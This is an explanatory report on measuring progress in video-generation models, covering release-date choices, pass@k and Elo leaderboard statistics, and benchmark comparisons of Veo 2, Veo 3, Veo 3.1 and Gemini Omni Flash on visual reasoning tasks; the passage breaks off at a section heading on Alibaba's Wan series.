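# How fast video-generation models improve between releases, and what that implies for forecasting

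## How video models are released, tested and scored

A video-generation model is an AI system that produces a video clip from a text prompt, a starting image or both. Google, ByteDance, Kuaishou and many smaller companies offer such models and replace them often, sometimes within a few months. Some new versions score far higher than the last. Whether such a jump helps forecast the next one depends on which dates define the interval between releases and what the score measures.

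### What goes in and what comes out

*Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as modelling p(y|x), where x is the input and y is a sequence of frames. The model learns which clips plausibly go with which prompts, then draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore give a good clip on one attempt and a bad one on the next, and any serious test has to account for this variation.

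Most current systems are diffusion models. During training, developers add noise to compressed versions of real clips, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, guided by the prompt. Unlike a still image, a video has to stay consistent from frame to frame, which is the hard part. Hu and colleagues describe flickering, a common failure in earlier systems in which a face or texture changes as the clip runs.

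Video models generate short clips. In the most direct design, the network relates every part of every frame to every other part. The work in that step grows with the square of the number of frames, so doubling a clip's length quadruples the computation. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash* gives typical limits for a 2026 model: 3 to 10 seconds at 24 frames per second, or at most 240 frames. Users can make longer videos by extension, in which the model continues from the end of an existing clip. The clip length in a specification usually refers to the output of one generation, not the longest video someone can assemble.

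Native audio is speech, sound effects or music that the model generates together with the picture. Without it, a clip is silent until someone adds a soundtrack. Sound can affect a clip's score, because a viewer may reject a clip that looks fine if its speech is badly synchronised. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, therefore rates silent clips and clips with sound separately and never pairs a silent clip with one that has sound, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*.

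### One version, several dates

Developers tend to announce a version on one day but release it to the public in stages. A preview is an early release that the developer may still change or withdraw. General availability means the developer offers the model as a finished product, ready for other companies to build on.

A video model's announcement, public ranking and developer release can be weeks apart, as they were for Google's Gemini Omni Flash. Google announced it on 19 May 2026, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI agents and video generation with Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). Paying subscribers began to get it in Google's app that day, and in *Introducing Gemini Omni* Google promised developers access "in the coming weeks". Arena, a website where the public votes on the output of AI models, added it to its text-to-video ranking on 11 June, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.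 Google released the developer preview on 30 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*.

The next version, 1.1, was a point release, meaning a version numbered as an update to its predecessor. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* announced it on 27 August. Google opened it to developers and subscribers that day, and Arena listed it the same day. Google described it to developers as the generally available version, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* listed it under "Preview" with the same release date.

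The release interval is the time between two successive versions, measured between either their announcements or their dates of public availability. For this pair, the announcements are 100 days apart, as are the dates the versions became available to subscribers. The dates they became available to developers are 58 days apart, and their leaderboard listings are 77 days apart. If version 1.1 had gained points over its predecessor, dividing the gain by 58 days instead of 100 would make progress look 1.7 times as fast.

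The time between releases can be measured using either announcement dates or availability dates. Announcement dates are closer to when the company had a working model, though a company under pressure can announce early. Availability dates mark when outsiders could check the claims. It is a mistake to mix the two, for instance by measuring from the day outside developers got the old version to the day the company announced the new one.

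### Tests with right answers

A task suite is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking each output right or wrong or giving it a grade. A problem might be a picture of a maze with an instruction to move a dot to the exit without crossing a wall. The success rate is the share of attempts that are right under the rule.

Because the output is random, researchers often allow several attempts per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of solving a problem, the probability that at least one of k succeeds is 1 - (1 - p)^k. For example, a model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107, so its pass@10 on that problem is about 89%.

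The same model can score 20% on a problem by its plain success rate and 89% by pass@10, and both figures are correct. Pass@10 suits a user who can make ten clips and recognize one that worked, while the plain success rate suits someone who needs the first clip to be right.

The choice also changes how large a gain looks. If one model's success rate on a problem doubles from 20% to 40%, its pass@10 rises from 89% to 99%. If another's rises from 2% to 10%, a much smaller step in percentage points, its pass@10 rises from 18% to 65%. A forecaster who saw only the pass@10 figures would think the first model had barely improved and the second had improved very quickly.

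The formula can't give pass@10 for a whole suite from the average success rate, because the result depends on how successes are spread across problems. A model that averages 20% might solve every problem one time in five, which gives a pass@10 of 89%. Or it might solve a fifth of the problems every time and the rest never, in which case extra attempts don't help and pass@10 is 20%. Real suites presumably fall somewhere in between, so pass@10 has to be measured by making repeated attempts at each problem.

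Even with repeated attempts, the obvious calculation is slightly off. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which deals with computer programs rather than video, warns that putting an observed success rate into the formula gives too low a result on average. The remedy is to make n attempts, count the c successes, and compute the chance that k attempts picked from those n, without picking any twice, include at least one success:

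pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 90.5%, close to the 89% from the simple formula. With 4 successes in 20 attempts, it is 95.7%. The observed success rate is 20% in both cases, so much of a small difference between two models' pass@10 scores may come from the number of attempts and the formula used.

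Task suites cost little to rerun, and a score of 60% means the same thing next year if nobody changes the problems or the judging. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, grant that tests with fixed answers are inexpensive and reproducible, but object that the questions can leak into training data and that many real uses have no right answer to check against. The second objection is especially serious for video, because it's possible to check whether a dot leaves a maze, but there is no answer key for whether a storm at sea looks convincing.

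### Scores from votes

To compare clips of a storm at sea, evaluators ask people which one they prefer. A preference leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between pairs of videos that different models made from the same prompt. The two main ones for video are Arena's text-to-video leaderboard and Artificial Analysis's Video Arena.

The voting is blind. On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, gets two clips from two anonymous models and picks one. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. Artificial Analysis writes the prompts itself and screens its evaluators. It randomly assigns the clips to the left or right, and evaluators can vote only after both clips have played for at least eight seconds.

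The usual way to turn the votes into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a single strength, s, and assumes that A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^(sB - sA)). Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Voters don't have to compare every pair, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the fitted model ranks A above C.

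Leaderboards publish these strengths as Elo ratings, after the system that ranks chess players. An Elo rating is a relative score fitted to pairwise votes, in which the gap between two models gives the expected share of votes for each. The scale uses powers of ten and sets 400 points equal to odds of ten to one:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

P is the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model, and d is its lead in points. For a lead of 100, 10^(-0.25) is 0.56, so P is 1/1.56, or 0.64.

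| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Direct votes needed to rule out a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53.6% | about 750 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |
| 200 | 76.0% | about 15 |

The last column gives the number of votes at which a 95% interval for the share would no longer include one half, if the votes split exactly as expected. Small leads take many votes to establish. The calculation uses the Wilson interval, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for win rates.

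Unlike vote shares, rating points add up across versions. Two successive gains of 100 points put the newest version 200 points above the oldest, so viewers should prefer the newest 76% of the time. With a lead of 25 points, almost half of voters still preferred the other clip, though such a lead looks decisive at the top of a ranking.

Chess federations update Elo ratings after every game. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces code with a step size of 4, so a win over an equally rated opponent adds 4 × (1 - 0.5) = 2 points. This method gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for a player who is still learning. But a released model normally doesn't change. LMSYS, the group that started Arena, gave that as a reason in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) for switching to a Bradley-Terry fit of all votes at once, though the scale is still called Elo. LMSYS also noted that companies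 can alter a hosted model without notice.

### How much a rating can bear

Every rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so leaderboards print a confidence interval beside it. If the voting were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals calculated from it would contain the true rating. On 6 March, Arena (2026) rated its top text-to-video model 1381 ± 16, from 5,537 votes, and its fourth 1367 ± 9, from 18,963 votes. The two intervals, 1365 to 1397 and 1358 to 1376, overlap. If the two errors are independent, the 14-point lead has an uncertainty of about ±18 points.

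Arena turns such overlaps into a rank spread. A model's worst plausible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. That day, the first-place model's interval bottomed out at 1365 and five other models' intervals reached above that, so it could have ranked anywhere from first to sixth.

Published intervals are probably a little too narrow. Artificial Analysis notes that its calculation treats votes as independent, though votes from one person or on one prompt may lean the same way. Developers can also test several unreleased variants on Arena under code names before making one public. Choosing the variant with the highest score tends to overstate its quality, because each score is noisy. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* partly addresses this by requiring at least 1,000 votes, usually more, and by marking a score from anonymous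 testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release.

Even a rating with a narrow interval measures a model's quality only relative to other models. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every model's rating changes no predictions. A leaderboard therefore has to set its scale by convention, for example by fixing the rating of one model, called the anchor. Artificial Analysis uses Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, as its anchor and sets its rating to 1,000. Arena's scale has a different zero, so a 1,100 on one site can't be compared with a 1,400 on the other. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the usual conversion to chess-like numbers "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

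A model's rating can also change without any change to the model. When Arena moved its video voting from the chat service Discord to the web, it told users to expect some shifts in scores because new voters bring new prompts and languages. The safest way to measure the gain between two versions is therefore to compare their ratings in a single snapshot. Subtracting an old version's rating last winter from a new version's rating today mixes the improvement with changes in the voters, the prompts and the competing models.

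A forecaster wants a rate of improvement, the spread of that rate, and two dates for each version. The rate is in percentage points or Elo points per month, with the kind of release interval stated. The spread includes the error in each score and how much the gains differ from one release to the next. A single pair of versions can give a rate but can't show how much the gains differ. The two dates are when the version was released and when it was measured. Without them, nobody can check whether a forecast used only what people knew at the time.

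## Veo 2 to Veo 3: seven visual tasks, about half a year apart

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two of Google's video-generation models, Veo 2 and Veo 3, by giving both the same problems under the same rules. Veo 3 scored much higher on most of the seven kinds of visual problem, which ranged from tracing outlines to solving mazes. The researchers all worked at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. They concluded that video models will become general-purpose tools for computer vision, as language models did for text, but the scores alone don't establish this.

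### The dates

Google announced Veo 2 on 16 December 2024, in van den Oord and Roman's *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3* (2024). At first people could use it only in VideoFX, an experimental Google tool with a waitlist. Developers got access on 15 April 2025, the date of Lacombe, Fortin and Vernade's *Bring your ideas to life* (2025).

Google announced Veo 3 on 20 May 2025 and opened it the same day to subscribers of its Ultra plan in the United States (Collins, 2025, *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools*). Google's cloud customers got a public preview on 26 June (Gelman, 2025, *You dream it, Veo creates it*), and general availability followed on 29 July (Gelman, 2025, *Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast are now generally available*).

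Wiedemer and colleagues report that Veo 2 was announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025, and that Veo 3 was announced in May 2025 and released in July 2025. They describe the two versions as "roughly within half a year of each other". The announcements were 155 days apart, or about five months, and the releases were 105 days apart, or a little over three months. The gap exceeds half a year only when measured from Veo 2's announcement to Veo 3's release, which is 225 days.

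Neither count fits the tests exactly. Each test starts from an image. Veo 2 had let developers generate video from images since April, while Google said at the end of July that Veo 3 would offer this to cloud customers in August. An outsider repeating the comparison would therefore have waited about four months between versions. The team also tested a preview of Veo 3, not the finished release.

### An image, an instruction and eight seconds of video

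The study tests zero-shot performance, meaning the model gets an instruction but no extra training for the task. For each problem, the researchers supplied a written instruction and a still image, which became the first frame. The model generated eight seconds of video at 24 frames per second.

Veo tends to keep animating a scene after finishing the task. Asked to turn a photograph into a line drawing, it might produce an excellent drawing after three seconds and spoil it by the eighth. The researchers therefore scored several tasks twice, once on the frame closest to the answer key (best frame) and once on the final frame (last frame). The best-frame score is generous because, with ten attempts, it picks the best of 1,920 frames, and a user without the answer key would not know which one to pick. The last-frame score can be too harsh, but it is closer to what someone would get by running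 the model and taking the result.

For some visual problems, the answer is a movement, such as a dot travelling through a maze a little further in each frame. Wiedemer and colleagues use the term chain-of-frames for solving a visual problem step by step across the frames of a generated video. They took the name from chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer.

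The study covers 18,384 videos, including 744 from a broad survey of Veo 3 alone, with 12 attempts at each of 62 tasks. The researchers judged the survey videos by eye. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 attempts but popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one. With one success in 12, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 35%. Results can also depend on how strict the judge is. In 11 of 12 clips, a person used a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium, but the tool avoided passing through the glass in only one.

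The survey gives an idea of what Veo 3 could do in 2025, but it can't be used to measure progress because the team didn't run Veo 2 on it. The other 17,640 videos cover the seven tasks with numerical scores, and nearly all of them were used to compare the two versions.

### A maze from first frame to score

For the smallest mazes, the researchers generated 50 random layouts on a 5×5 grid. Each image had white paths, black walls, a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal. They instructed the model to slide the red circle along the white path until it stopped on the green one, without touching the black areas or moving the camera. Each version made 500 clips, ten per maze.

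The researchers then extracted the red circle's path frame by frame. A clip failed if the circle jumped over or cut through a wall, or if the goal moved. It succeeded if the circle reached the goal without an illegal move. Veo 2 mostly failed early in the clip.

Veo 2 solved 7 of the 50 mazes (14%) and Veo 3 solved 39 (78%), counting a maze as solved if at least one of ten clips was correct (pass@10).

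Veo 3's success rate per clip could be much lower than its pass@10 of 78%. The possible rate ranges from 7.8% (39 of 500 clips), if each of the 39 solved mazes had exactly one good clip, to 78%, if every clip of those mazes was good. If all 50 mazes were equally hard, a pass@10 of 78% would imply a success rate of about 14% per clip, and Veo 2's pass@10 of 14% would imply about 1.5%. On that assumption, Veo 3 was about nine times as reliable per clip as Veo 2.

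The gain was smaller on larger mazes. Pass@10 rose from 2% to 38% on 7×7 grids, and from 2% to 12% on 9×9 grids. On the 9×9 grids, Veo 2 solved one maze and Veo 3 solved six, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. The researchers also drew ten irregular mazes by hand and flipped and rotated them to make 40. Veo 2 solved none of these and Veo 3 solved 75%. The same upgrade therefore raised the success rate by 10, 36, 64 or 75 percentage points, depending on the maze.

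It is less clear that chain-of-frames is the reason. Nano Banana, a Google model that edits still images, drew the whole route at once and solved 74%, 40% and 22% of the mazes at the three grid sizes. It did about as well as Veo 3 on the two smaller sizes and better on the largest. But it solved none of the irregular mazes, so moving step by step seems to have helped there. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, solved 92% of the 5×5 mazes when it got them as text characters, but only 8% of the 9×9 ones.

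### All seven tasks

| Task and measure | Attempts | Veo 2 | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detection, best frame | 10 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Edge detection, last frame | 10 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Segmentation, best frame, green background | 10 | about 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Segmentation, best frame, white background | 10 | about 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Segmentation, last frame, green background | 10 | about 0.4 | 0.56 |
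| Segmentation, last frame, white background | 10 | about 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Object extraction, last frame | 10 | 63% | 93% |
| Image editing, correct edit | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Image editing, correct edit and no other change | 1 | 10% | 60% |
| Mazes, 5×5 | 10 | 14% | 78% |
| Mazes, 7×7 | 10 | 2% | 38% |
| Mazes, 9×9 | 10 | 2% | 12% |
| Mazes, irregular | 10 | 0% | 75% |
| Symmetry, shapes, best frame | 10 | 20% | 88% |
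| Symmetry, shapes, last frame | 10 | 0% | 44% |
| Symmetry, random patterns, best frame | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Symmetry, random patterns, last frame | 10 | 0% | 72% |
| Analogies, colour | 1 | 68% | 95% |
| Analogies, size | 1 | 40% | 67% |
| Analogies, reflection | 1 | 23% | 29% |
| Analogies, rotation | 1 | 22% | 19% |

For **edge detection**, the models had to turn 50 photographs into line drawings. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of drawn edges that are in the answer key and R is the share of the answer key's edges that the model drew. A perfect drawing scores 1. Veo 3 scored 0.77, compared with 0.57 for Veo 2 and 0.90 for a model built for edge detection. Part of the remaining gap exists because Veo 3 lost points for drawing foliage and tyre treads that the human annotators had left out of the answer key.

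**Segmentation** meant covering each object in a photograph with its own flat colour. The score is the area where the model's patch and the real object overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The researchers chose 50 easy photographs with one to three large objects. They asked for a green background in one run and a white one in another, and Veo 3 did better with green, possibly because its training videos included a lot of green-screen footage. With a white background and last-frame scoring, Veo 3 hardly improved on Veo 2, so a team that tested only that combination would have missed the improvement.

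In **object extraction**, the model had to line up all the animals in a picture against a white background, and a program counted the separate shapes in the last frame. The 54 pictures each held between one and nine animals. Ten random guesses from one to nine would include the right number with probability 1 - (8/9)^10, or 69%. Veo 2's 63% is no better than guessing, while Veo 3 scored 93%. If all the pictures were equally hard, Veo 3 would need to be right on only 23% of attempts to reach that score, compared with 11% for a random guess.

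**Image editing** gives better evidence, because each model got one attempt per picture. The task was to make a single change, such as turning a fire hydrant red, and three people judged the results. Veo 3 made the right change in every picture, and Veo 2 did so in 20% of them. However, in 40% of the pictures Veo 3 also changed something it should have left alone, for instance by zooming. The percentages are rough because there were only 30 pictures, but chance can't explain the gap between the models in making the right change.

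The **symmetry** task used a grid of 10 by 16 cells with a pattern on the left half. The model had to mirror the pattern on the right, and one wrong cell meant failure. Half of the 50 patterns were recognisable shapes such as letters, and half were random. The appendix is probably wrong to describe the scores as single-attempt results, because in a separate experiment with the same instruction, Veo 3 solved only 42% of the shapes and 65% of the random patterns on the first attempt.

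In an **analogy** problem, the model is shown an object before and after a change and must make the same change to a second object. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the result with three possible answers and chose the nearest, so guessing would score 33%. Its choices matched the researchers' more than 88% of the time. Veo 3 did much better than Veo 2 on colour and size. On reflection and rotation, both versions scored below chance, so their errors were consistent. A majority vote over ten attempts lowered the scores further.

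When they failed, Veo 2 tended to copy the second object unchanged, while Veo 3 tended to reflect or rotate it along the wrong axis. That looks like partial progress, since Veo 3 had learned what kind of change to make. Both errors were marked wrong, though, and the score for rotation fell from 22% to 19%.

### How much of the gain comes from the wording

Small changes to the instruction can move these scores as much as a new version does. Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten wordings of the symmetry task on Veo 3, with one attempt per pattern. Depending on the wording, scores ranged from 8% to 48% on shapes and from 4% to 68% on random patterns. The 64-point difference on random patterns equals the whole gain from Veo 2 to Veo 3 on 5×5 mazes. The best wording told the model to reflect the pattern instantly along the central vertical axis and leave the existing colours alone. One of the worst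 asked for a smooth, realistic animation that completed the pattern.

The main comparison gave both versions the same instructions, but the researchers chose those instructions carefully and compared wordings only on Veo 3. If the instructions that suit Veo 3 don't suit Veo 2, the measured gain is too large. Better wording is unlikely to lift Veo 2 from zero to 75% on irregular mazes. The problem is more serious for segmentation, where changing the background colour alone moved Veo 3's last-frame score from 0.42 to 0.56.

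A language model in Google's cloud service rewrites each instruction before the video model receives it. The researchers treated the two models as one system, and they accept that the language model probably found the solution on some tasks, such as a small Sudoku. To check the others, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the starting images for the mazes, the symmetry patterns and a robot navigation problem. It could not solve them reliably. On 5×5 mazes shown as images, its success rate was 16%, so a rewriter of similar ability is unlikely to have worked out the routes for Veo 3.

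The check doesn't rule out some help from the rewriter, which may still turn a vague instruction into a clear one even if it can't solve a maze. Clear wording made a difference of up to 64 points on symmetry. If Google improved the rewriter between versions, some of the gain came from the rewriter. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes how to switch it off. Runware, which resells access to video models, states in its documentation that the switch works for Veo 2 but not for Veo 3. If so, its customers can't compare the two video models without the rewriter.

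Where the gain came from matters for a forecast, because language models and video models may improve at different rates. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the product can do.

### From seven tasks to general-purpose vision

Wiedemer and colleagues call the gain between the two versions a "massive and consistent improvement". They take it as evidence that video models will become the foundation models of computer vision, meaning large models that people can adapt or instruct to do many different tasks. They argue by analogy with language models. Ten years ago, translation, summarising and question-answering each had their own systems. Then developers trained large models to continue text from the web, and these models could do all three when prompted. Video models are also trained to generate, using web-scale data, and Veo 3 can do a range of visual tasks that nobody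 deliberately trained it to do.

The analogy has some force, because gains on tasks as different as editing a photograph and steering through a maze are hard to explain by an improvement specific to one kind of task. It could hold even though the video model trails specialised systems. The researchers point out that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, also scored well below specialised systems on many tasks, and that general-purpose models later replaced most of those systems. They also expect the high cost of generating video to fall, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of language-model performance drops between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

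Many of the gains can fairly be called "massive", but "consistent" is more doubtful because it depends on which tasks the researchers chose. They left physical understanding out of the numerical comparison because other tests already cover it. They also list tasks that Veo 3 failed, including estimating depth, tying a knot, solving a jigsaw and showing a glass break when it falls. Tests of those tasks would have shown little or no improvement, since Veo 3 still failed them. The seven tasks are a reasonable sample of what Veo 3 had begun to do, but they weren't drawn at random from everything a general-purpose vision model would have to do.

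DeepMind's researchers were testing their own company's product and might not have published a disappointing comparison. But they used models that anyone could pay to use, and they published their instructions and scoring rules, so outsiders could check the work. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and found it not yet reliable on its own.

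The researchers' first reply to those who find the scores unimpressive is that every score is a lower bound. A model might fail a maze drawn as a black-and-white grid and solve the same maze drawn as a video game, so a failure shows only that one way of presenting the task didn't work. This is right about each model's score, but the gain between the two models isn't a lower bound. If Veo 2 could have scored more than 14% and Veo 3 more than 78%, the true gain might be larger or smaller than 64 points.

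The other reply in "Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" is that scores rise from one attempt to ten "with no signs of a plateau", so more attempts, automatic checking and further training should push performance higher. This is plausible for mazes, because a program can check each route and discard the bad clips. But pass@k can never fall as k grows, and on object extraction even guessing rises from 11% to 69% over ten attempts. Without a checker, the user needs another way to choose among the ten clips, and choosing by majority lowered scores on reflections and rotations.

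The researchers seem to have become a little more cautious. In its September 2025 abstract, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, by Wiedemer and colleagues, said that video models were "on a path to becoming unified, generalist vision foundation models". Its abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, says they "may be" on that path.

The comparison's biggest weakness for forecasting is that it covers only two versions. A straight line fits any two scores, and its slope depends heavily on the task. On 5×5 mazes, the gain was 64 percentage points in the 155 days between announcements, or 12.6 a month. At that rate, a later model would solve every 5×5 maze by mid-July 2025, less than two months after Google announced Veo 3. On 9×9 mazes, the gain was about 2 percentage points a month, which would lead to a perfect score in early 2029. Both rates are about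 one and a half times as fast if measured between release dates instead of announcements.

Neither date is very reliable. Success rates often rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off near 100%, and comparing only two versions can't show where a task is on that curve. The 9×9 mazes may have been just short of the steep part in 2025, in which case the straight line predicts success years too late. Or longer routes may need an ability that Veo 3 lacked, in which case the line is too optimistic. Distinguishing these cases requires testing at least a third version on the same mazes.

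## After Veo 3: did the next models keep improving at visual reasoning?

In tests, models released after Veo 3 improved unevenly at visual reasoning. At the pace Google set between Veo 2 and Veo 3, its next model would have solved every 5×5 maze within ten attempts by mid-July 2025. But Veo 3.1 did no better than Veo 3.0 on a small set of puzzles, and may have done worse. Gemini Omni Flash, which Google announced in May 2026, was clearly better than Veo 3.1 at showing where a rolling ball would land. By August 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 had passed Veo 3.1 on two broad tests of visual reasoning.

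### Veo 3.0 and Veo 3.1 on the same 75 puzzles

Deng (2025), in *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, gave six video models the same 75 puzzles, 15 of each kind:

- **Chess:** play the move that gives checkmate at once.
- **Mazes:** move a green dot to a red flag on a 3×3 grid.
- **Sudoku:** fill in the one missing number on a 3×3 grid.
- **Mental rotation:** move the camera halfway round a structure of eight or nine cubes.
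- **Raven's matrices:** complete a 3×3 pattern of shapes, as in an intelligence test.

For each puzzle, each model received a starting image and a written instruction and made one eight-second clip. Human graders and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, scored the clips from 1 to 5 against the solution, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. Their scores agreed closely (correlation 0.95).

| Model | Puzzles solved, of 75 | Success rate |
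|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 51 | 68.0% |
| Veo 3.0 (Google) | 35 | 46.7% |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 26 | 34.7% |
| Gen-4 Turbo (Runway) | 18 | 24.0% |
| Wan 2.2 (Alibaba) | 8 | 10.7% |
| Ray 2 (Luma) | 1 | 1.3% |

Veo 3.1 solved nine fewer puzzles than Veo 3, but the difference could be due to chance. If all the puzzles were equally hard, two equally good models would differ by nine or more about one time in six. Some kinds of puzzle were much harder than others, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 4. The test is therefore good evidence against another jump like the one from Veo 2 to Veo 3, at least on these puzzles, but it doesn't establish that Veo 3.1 got worse.

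The sharpest contrast in Deng's account was on Sudoku, where Veo 3.0 was "almost flawless" and Veo 3.1 "middling". With only 15 grids, Veo 3.1 would have to miss at least five for its difference from a perfect score to look unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing more kinds of puzzle also makes it more likely that at least one will show such a gap by chance. Neither version solved any chess problems, and each solved about half of the mazes.

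The two versions were also accessed differently. Deng ran Veo 3.1 through WaveSpeed, a company that resells access to video models. If WaveSpeed's settings differed from Google's, for instance in prompt rewriting, some of the drop may come from those settings rather than the video model.

### How Veo 3 could solve 78% of mazes or under 4%

Veo 3 scored 3.67% on 240 mazes in *MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). Wiedemer and colleagues had reported 78% for the same model on 5×5 mazes. Both figures can be right, and the number of attempts explains much of the difference.

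The 78% is a pass@10 score. Cai and colleagues made five clips for each of 240 mazes, and their score of 3.67% appears to be an average over all 1,200 clips, because it equals 44 out of 1,200 and doesn't match any whole number of mazes out of 240.

Converting the ten-attempt scores to success rates per clip removes most of the apparent twentyfold disagreement. If mazes of the same size were equally hard, Veo 3's scores on the three grid sizes would imply success rates of about 14%, 5% and 1% per clip, or 7% on average. The rate would be higher if some mazes were easier than others. Conversely, ten independent attempts with a 3.67% chance each would solve about 31% of mazes, compared with Veo 3's average of 43% across the three grid sizes.

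The scoring rule probably explains some of the rest. In MMGR, a program checks the pixels and gives a clip zero unless the path reaches the target without crossing a wall, the maze stays unaltered, and the solution unfolds in an acceptable way. Wiedemer and colleagues also failed clips in which the circle cut through a wall or the goal moved, but MMGR fails clips for any change to the maze. That rule is hard for Veo 3, which often made unrequested changes in the image-editing task too.

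The mazes and the instructions differed too. Cai and colleagues used two maze-generating algorithms, three difficulty levels and four arrangements of start and goal. Their easy mazes include 3×3 grids, smaller than any in the earlier study, so their mazes weren't all harder. But they didn't tune their setup to each task, whereas Wiedemer and colleagues worded their instructions carefully. Veo 3's scores can depend heavily on wording.

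The contrast is even starker on Sudoku. Veo 3.0 was nearly perfect on Deng's grids, but both it and Sora 2 scored zero on MMGR's. Deng's puzzles had one gap and three possible numbers, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. MMGR uses 4×4 and 9×9 grids with more gaps, and the model must also leave every given number unchanged.

Even the ranking of developers depends on the test. Sora 2 solved 13 of Deng's 15 mazes, far more than either Veo model, but none of MMGR's. Across MMGR's ten tasks, Veo 3 led on five, Sora 2 led on four, and they tied at zero on Sudoku. Veo 3 scored 60% to Sora 2's 0% at navigating to a nearby target in a panoramic view, while Sora 2 scored 76% to Veo 3's 42% on basic physical interactions. A forecaster therefore can't measure progress by comparing Veo 3's score in one study with Veo 3.1's in another.

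### From Veo 3.1 to Gemini Omni Flash

*Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two successive Google models on VPCT, a test of 100 line drawings in which a ball rolls down a series of ramps towards three buckets. The model animates each drawing, and a program records where the ball lands. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, ran the full test ten times per model. They then repeated it after using an image editor to turn each drawing into a photorealistic image of a billiard ball and wooden shelves.

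| Version of the scene | Veo 3.1 | Gemini Omni Flash | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line drawing | 41.3% | 56.3% | 15.0 |
| Realistic picture | 59.3% | 67.5% | 8.2 |

Each score is based on 1,000 clips, so neither gain looks like chance. Deng had tested Veo 3.1 by December 2025, so the two models were at least five months apart, and the gain on the drawings was at most about three points a month. That rate is based on single attempts, so it isn't comparable with the monthly gains on mazes, which came from ten attempts.

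The smaller gain, on realistic pictures, is probably the better measure of progress in simulating a rolling ball. Language models have become good at this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro picks the right bucket for 96% of the drawings. Google's prompt rewriter could therefore be supplying some of the answers, and a better rewriter could have contributed to the 15-point gain on the drawings. To stop a rewriter from simply naming the bucket, Geirhos and colleagues removed the buckets from the realistic pictures and scored where the ball landed.

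That 96% is a reason to be cautious about fast-rising scores. When the researchers turned the buckets upside down, so that no ball could fall in, Gemini 3.1 Pro still named a bucket almost every time and was right on only 4% of the drawings. When asked directly, it could tell that the buckets were upside down. It had apparently learned to follow the ramps without considering whether the ball could enter the bucket.

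Redrawing the pictures helped Veo 3.1 more than changing the model did. Realistic pictures raised its score by 18 points, putting it above Gemini Omni Flash's score on the original drawings. Changing the picture or the instruction had an even larger effect when the task was to sort three numbers. Veo 3.1 succeeded in 4% of attempts with the original picture and instruction, 76% with the best of 20 new pictures, and 86% with the best of 20 new instructions. The researchers chose the best versions after seeing results on only five problems, so the 76% and 86% figures are too high, but chance can't explain a rise from 4% to 86%.

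Geirhos and colleagues conclude that tests with abstract drawings underestimate what video models can do, and recommend testing them on realistic scenes where possible. They found that objects in abstract scenes tend to appear, vanish or change shape, which spoils the problem before the model can solve it. In one small experiment with Veo 3.1, the share of clips with a consistent scene rose from 0% to 59% as the researchers made the picture more realistic. This matters for forecasts because scores on abstract puzzles could rise quickly if newer models keep drawings more stable, even without much improvement in planning or physics.

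### Two upgrades in Alibaba's Wan series

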